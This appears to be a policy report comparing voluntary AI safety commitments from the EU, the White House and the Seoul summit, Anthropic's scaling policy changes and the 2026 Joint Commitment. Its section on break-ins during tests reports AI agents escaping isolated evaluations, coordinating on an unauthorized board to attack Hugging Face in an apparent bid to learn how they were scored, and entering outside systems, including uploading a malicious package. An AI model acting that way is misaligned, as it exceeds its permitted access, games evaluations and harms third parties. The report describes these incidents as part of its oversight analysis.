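2. Examine each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
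3. Test the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff, and add safeguards where the risk is too high.
4. Send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, before releasing it in the EU.
5. Protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

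### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed had counted more than 25 in 2025, but all the large developers it named are still on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the code and called the rest overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

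Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," according to Euronews (2025). If he was right, Meta's refusal made sense, because the extra measures would have burdened it more than the easier paperwork helped.

No Chinese developer has signed either. Companies that provide their models in the EU have to follow the Act wherever they are based, but the AI Office may find it harder to check a company with no staff or offices in Europe.

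Meta was still bound by the Act after it refused the code, just as X was still bound by the Digital Services Act after it left the disinformation code.

### The powers behind the AI code

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information from developers, get access to their models for evaluation, require them to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor 2026). It can also order a company to take a model off the market. A developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum under SB 53.

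The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026, but not for the powers over general-purpose models. An amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for some "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). While the Omnibus was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that it did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines entered into force slightly late, on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

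Earlier in 2026, the Commission wanted access to new models with strong hacking abilities but needed the developers' consent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was already in talks with the Commission, while Anthropic proved more difficult. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed out that developers would have to provide information and access from August, as Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe.

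The power to inspect models doesn't guarantee enough staff to do it. According to the same article, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a policy group, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### The first months of enforcement

Outsiders can't yet score compliance with the AI code as academics scored the disinformation reports, because developers send their model reports to the AI Office and do not have to publish them in full. The best evidence comes from the incidents of summer 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, broke into other organizations' systems during tests.

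In a report carried by Euronext, EU officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public learned of them. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a corporate blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The officials were better placed to know than Benifei, though they did not say how far in advance the companies had told them.

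The companies then voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews story cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The office could now demand more. It had sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for further details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

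This is modest evidence that the law helps. Without it, the office would have had only what the companies chose to send. But the office has not announced a fine or a finding against either company, and its authority over these incidents is in doubt. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions," so the Commission can argue that the Act applies, but no court has ruled on whether that phrase includes an agent that escapes from a simulated test. If the lawyers are right, signatories' promises about testing unreleased models have no more legal backing than the platforms' promises had in 2018.

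### Did the companies write both codes?

Critics argue that companies shape the text of such codes, so putting a law behind one merely gives the companies' preferences official approval. This is largely true of the disinformation code. Platforms and advertisers wrote the 2018 version, and in 2025 the platforms chose which of their promises auditors would check.

Thirteen independent experts, by contrast, drew up the AI code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. They consulted widely and held separate workshops with AI developers, so companies had ample opportunity to press for weaker wording. Most of the largest Western developers then signed, which might mean that the code requires little of them. Many had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. But if the industry had dictated the text, Meta would have had less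 reason to reject it.

Defenders can reply that companies' influence over a code matters less when a statute sets the minimum. In 2018 the Commission had no such statute to rely on if it rejected the platforms' draft. In 2025 it could have refused to endorse a weak AI code, and the Act would still have required developers to evaluate their models, reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

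How far that reply holds depends on how specific the statute is. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce risks but largely leaves the method to them, so when they dropped most of their commitments to fact-checkers, no article of the Act obliged them to restore those commitments. The AI Act is more specific about what developers must do, but it doesn't say how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The code fills in some of this and leaves the rest to the companies' own frameworks. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarized by Uuk, warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them, starting with the computing power developers use and the results of their evaluations.

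## The 2023 White House AI commitments and what firms did with them

In July 2023, two years before the EU's AI code appeared, seven American AI companies made eight safety promises at the White House. No American law on advanced AI backed those promises, and Congress was only beginning to discuss one.

### Washington in mid-2023

ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months when the White House announced the commitments. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the immunity that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, announced expert forums for the autumn, so the Senate's main effort would not produce a bill before then.

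President Biden could direct federal agencies, but he generally needed a statute to make a private company test its products, so the White House asked companies for voluntary commitments. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21 those four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, announced the commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them on September 12, and Apple joined in July 2024.

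### Eight promises

The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. test their models, with help from outside experts, for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which allow anyone who copies them to run it);
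4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
7. make research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy, a priority;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Several of these commitments were easy for the companies to accept. They already wanted to sell AI to hospitals and energy companies, and they had commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing their model weights. OpenAI had also hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

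The testing promise could have been expensive, but the companies did not explain how test results would affect their decisions to release a model, as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out. A company could find a serious danger, describe it in a report and release the model anyway without breaking the promise.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." The commitments were supposed to be replaced by law, not to replace it. The clause does not specify whether a state or European law would count.

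### No bill to withdraw

The White House gave up nothing in return for the commitments. It had no bill to shelve, and it called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. In September it described them as a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Part of that action came in October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest training runs and share their safety test results with the government. Congress did much less. Schumer's forums led to a roadmap in May 2024 that recommended $32 billion a year in research funding and left most questions about rules to committees.

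The commitments gave members of Congress who wanted to wait on AI legislation a reason to do so. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* noted at the time that the commitments were unenforceable and created no new regulation. But one of the companies' own advisers, the law firm Crowell & Moring, wrote in *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* that further government action was "sure to come."

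Congress's record suggests that it would probably have passed no AI law even without the commitments. It had still not passed the privacy law that the FTC asked for in 2000. The commitments therefore probably had little effect on the chances of a law. Because those chances were already low in July 2023, *p* in the payment formula was low, and the companies conceded little.

### Scoring the companies

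Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the most thorough check on the commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the promises of all 16 companies with what each had published by December 31, 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. A company earned that point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest.

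The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
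|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Testing | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Help with society's challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 | 11 or 10 |

The high score for watermarking is misleading. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them full marks because they had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average for all 30 falls from 53 to 47 percent.

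The paper gives two figures for the security of model weights, which differ only because Palantir gets no points in one place and all three in another. Either way, at least ten companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had published nothing that earned a point. Anthropic was the only leading developer to describe a program for detecting insiders who might steal weights.

All these scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, because they are based on what the companies chose to publish, and only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. A zero for weight security means that the researchers found no adequate public document. The company may have had excellent security and good reasons to keep the details from potential thieves.

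The method was generous in other ways. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also has no baseline from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but companies advertise that anyway.

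A smaller review had similar findings. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting.

The companies were also slow to open their models to government testers. At a British summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned the point for sharing information with the US government, because they had signed agreements with its AI Safety Institute.

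### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set out what level of severe risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below it, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold.

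The 2023 commitments, unlike the Seoul ones, contained no promise to stop. But the Seoul signatories also said that their approaches might "evolve" and that they would publicly explain any changes. A company that gave its reasons could therefore rewrite its framework, perhaps including the part about stopping, and argue that it was still keeping its word.

Four more companies had signed by the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists 12 frameworks published as of March 2025, a month after the French summit. Ten came from the original 16 signatories. xAI had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

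Late companies did not catch up. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 12 frameworks. Six signatories had none:

- Inflection AI, from the United States;
- Mistral AI, from France;
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates;
- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, from China.

IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Inflection, which had also signed the White House commitments, scored 37 percent on them. No government had the power to penalize a company for missing the deadline.

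### A new president

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the legal duty to report on large training runs, which had been the nearest thing to a federal backstop for the companies' promises. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the commitments themselves. They were the companies' own statements, so a president could not revoke them. But the new administration had no reason to ask whether the companies were honoring a predecessor's program.

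In early March 2025 the Midas Project, the group that later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Much of the practice survived. The largest developers kept testing their models with outsiders and publishing reports on most models. The government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Anthropic still named among its outside testers in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same month as the White House announcement, still shares information about risks among its members. In September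 2026 the Trump administration obtained its own safety promises from six companies, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The companies started to miss deadlines. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model.

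OpenAI's reason fits the 2023 text, which covers only models more powerful than any on the market at the time. The version for companies that joined in September 2023 covers models more powerful than the company's own best one, probably because few of those companies were near the frontier. Google's reason fits less well, because the text makes no exception for experiments and Google had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model.

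### A clause about rivals

The day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical blog post, describes this as letting the company lower its standards if a rival releases first. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

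The argument for such a clause is that if a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, holding back a similar one prevents little harm and loses customers. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it would do so while losing business to that rival. If every company has the same clause, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them.

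A third-party review in mid-2026 found that the leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols," according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made its biggest revision openly. It had published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy's "if-then" rules, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or pause development and release. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

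On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the two in detail.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards cannot keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Pause | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards already in place against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
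| Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing weights | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular public report | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety goals | Broad standards for later models | Published list of specific, nonbinding goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve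 alone. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Most of the firms in earlier cases made promises to avoid a law. Anthropic made this promise partly in the hope that laws would follow, because a law would bind its competitors too. Suppose Anthropic would lose 10 if every developer had to pause and 60 if it paused alone, and that keeping its promise was worth 30 to it in reputation and safety. If it put the chance of a law at 70 percent, its expected loss would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25, and the promise would be worth keeping. At 30 percent, the expected loss would rise to 45, and the promise would no longer be worth keeping. A falling chance of regulation can thus lead a firm to drop a promise even when it wanted the regulation.

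Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's old promise had always been conditional, and they doubt that the company would have paused. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency." The second, in October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also note that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

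They came to see the new policy more favorably. The old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. Now Anthropic can report that a risk is high without having to stop. But it can also report that a risk is unacceptable and release the model anyway, and a report attracts far less attention than a pause. They also worry that other companies will loosen their commitments too without adding the extra reporting, and they argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen them further.

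Anthropic appears to have met the Seoul requirement to explain its changes. It had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Whether the new policy is consistent with that promise depends on how broadly one reads the word "evolve", and no outside body has the job of deciding.

The new policy has produced some results. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one of its goals almost three months early. It had built an automated system that tries to get past its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the system's results with those of the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. It had also revised the policy four more times by July.

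On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that this was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company was also delaying the training of its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The essay followed one in September that had called for an industry-wide slowdown, and it asked for new guardrails on AI, as Lotz (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

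So a company can pause without having promised to, and it can also abandon a promise to pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was under growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, and that its shares rose on news of the pause. Investors evidently did not expect the pause to do much damage. But in February Anthropic had feared that pausing would let less careful rivals take the lead, and that would take months to show.

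## The 2026 Joint Commitment on frontier AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House alongside President Trump and leaders of five other companies, two months before Anthropic paused its releases. The new set of safety promises, dated September 29, 2026, is two pages long, and one of those pages is signatures. It was the Trump administration's third move that year to get AI developers to accept some checking of their models without compelling them.

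### A voluntary review before release

The first step was a set of testing agreements. By late May 2026, the Commerce Department had announced that frontier AI developers would let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed such agreements.

The White House then drafted an executive order to turn these agreements into a regular process. Under a leaked draft, a developer could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model." The National Security Agency would lead the classified testing that set the threshold. The developer could then give the government and selected "trusted partners" access up to 90 days before public release, so they could use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers found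 them. Every step was optional, and the draft stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. Trump said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had phoned that morning, reportedly to tell him the industry was worried that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law scholars, thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be, and concluded that voluntary measures were the most this administration would do on AI policy.

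Trump signed a lighter version on June 2 that cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change the industry's latest victory. There was also a practical case for the cut. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to review at a time under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day window, though reviewers would have only a third as long with each model.

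The order left the details to a framework that officials would write with the companies. On August 4, officials discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only the companies that might take part would know the details. In a September 9 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework.

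Officials have good reason to keep the classified tests secret, since publishing them would show attackers what to look for. They have less reason to keep the procedure secret, such as how long a review lasts and what happens if reviewers find a danger. Without that information, nobody outside the process can tell whether a company has kept its side of the arrangement.

### Break-ins during tests

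While officials worked on the framework, AI agents broke out of several companies' tests. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another in a hacking evaluation, communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Between July 30 and September 9 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic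 judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta also confirmed a break-in during a test, as did Google, according to The Indian Express (September 2026).

### The four steps

By September several AI executives were calling for a slower pace of development, Amodei most insistently. Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch on September 29, and the White House released the accord later that day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch and both companies had joined the White House commitments of 2023. xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments.

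The text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
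2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

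The design resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But in accounting, the law requires listed companies to have an outside auditor, regulators supervise the audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the findings go to its board. None of the four steps requires a company to publish anything or tell the government what the auditor found.

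Outside audits are still the most demanding of the four promises. California's SB 53 does not require them, and developers opposed SB 1047, which did. Earlier deals also promised outside audits, but the signatories of the EU's 2018 disinformation code never arranged theirs, and there is no public evidence that the online advertising networks did.

The accord has no deadline, so a company could appoint its first auditor in 2028 without breaking it. It sets no penalties and assigns no official or agency to enforce it. A company has to fix the problems its auditor finds, but it may release the model in the meantime. At Seoul in 2024, developers had at least promised to hold back models whose risks exceeded limits the developers had set themselves.

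The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps," and that their companies were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them. Unlike the 2023 commitments, which were to last until regulations replaced them, this promise has no end date. But the text has no backstop that would trigger codification, so a company that fails to take the steps comes no closer to regulation. A backstop might have committed the administration to support an audit law if any signatory had no auditor by a given date.

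The promises were also easy to make. Some of the measures are things the companies already do or had promised before, according to an Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding," and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) includes a comparison to a constitution in its headline. "Morally binding" means that the signatories ought to keep their word, but no court will make them because the accord is only a pledge. Duball noted that the announcement also included no way to enforce the promises. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

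As with other pledges, the FTC or a state attorney general could still sue a company for deception, for example if it claimed an audit that never happened. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse AI, but he did not mention the FTC. The states may be more likely to act, as California did when it sued OpenAI seven weeks after the accord.

Investors are another possible source of pressure. Anthropic had warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its agents could expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims," according to Duball. Shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company that tells investors it has an independent auditor and a board committee on safety gives those promises some legal force that the accord does not. A company that does not mention the accord to investors takes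 on no such risk.

### What supporters, critics and signatories made of it

Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that rapid technical change had made the solutions in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach. Johnson's point about rapid change is close to Wu's argument that fixed rules suit a young industry badly. But Wu's alternative to a rule was a threat from an agency that might act on it, whereas Trump promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

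The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that generally opposes regulation, approved of the accord with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

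Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the summer's break-ins, whose consequences Jia expects to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord does little to change that race because it relies on each company to check its own models, and a company that takes the checks seriously will sometimes release later than a rival that does not.

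In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." Zuckerberg called the accord a start and said the companies would do more. Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion." This suggests that Amodei signed the document without regarding its four steps as an answer. The November 30 essay, in which Amodei asked for new guardrails, also suggests this.

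### The bill that Cruz stopped

On the day of the White House lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill on frontier AI by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single objection blocks it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, then still unnumbered, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Unlike the review in the draft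 executive order that Trump had refused to sign in May, this one would have been mandatory, though the review period was half as long.

Cruz said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that "independent judges" should have a role. He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

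None of these reasons refers to the accord, which the White House had not yet released. Requests for unanimous consent on disputed bills usually fail, and senators often make them to put opponents on record. There is no evidence that the accord led Cruz to object, and he would probably have objected without it.

The accord made it easier for Congress's leaders to defend waiting to legislate. After the lunch, Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but committed to no legislation, and when he discussed next steps he talked about the industry's statement of principles, with its internal and external reviews. Before the accord, Johnson had shown no sign of wanting a law, so the accord probably did not stop a bill that the House was about to pass.

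Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before, and Anthropic paused its releases two months later. But each company decided for itself when to stop and will decide when to resume, and the bill was aimed at cases where a company would not stop voluntarily.

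Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested a middle course in which the industry would first work out which rules it could operate under, perhaps with a certificate like those for quality management, and legislators would learn from the result. Something similar worked in California because the legislature was ready to pass a law, SB 53, that made the safety frameworks developers had already promised a legal duty.

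### An overseer without legal powers

Trump said on September 29 that someone would be named within days to oversee the accord, after consultation with the industry, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise." On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An executive order signed on the day of the accord had directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Three other officials will reportedly lead the force with Clayton, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

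The force looks like the body Trump had promised, but its job is broader and vaguer than overseeing the accord. Duster's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (NPR, 2026) reports that the force will coordinate the government's engagement with AI. It will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton can ask a company whether it has appointed an auditor, but the company can decline to answer. Members of the force can use the powers of their own offices, but the accord gives them no new ones.

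Outsiders cannot easily judge the companies' progress on auditors and board committees, because the accord does not require them to announce either. Some already use outside evaluators. METR, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it examined a single incident after the fact, whereas the accord calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls work. Nobody has a measure for this accord equivalent to the FTC's undercover surveys, which were repeated several times between 2000 and 2012 and showed the public how often shops sold M-rated games to children.

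In early December some of the same companies signed another set of voluntary promises. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the firms that accepted the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier.

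### The bills before Congress in December

Members of Congress had meanwhile written several proposals to replace the voluntary commitments with legal requirements. The three leading proposals in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main difference from the others |
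|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
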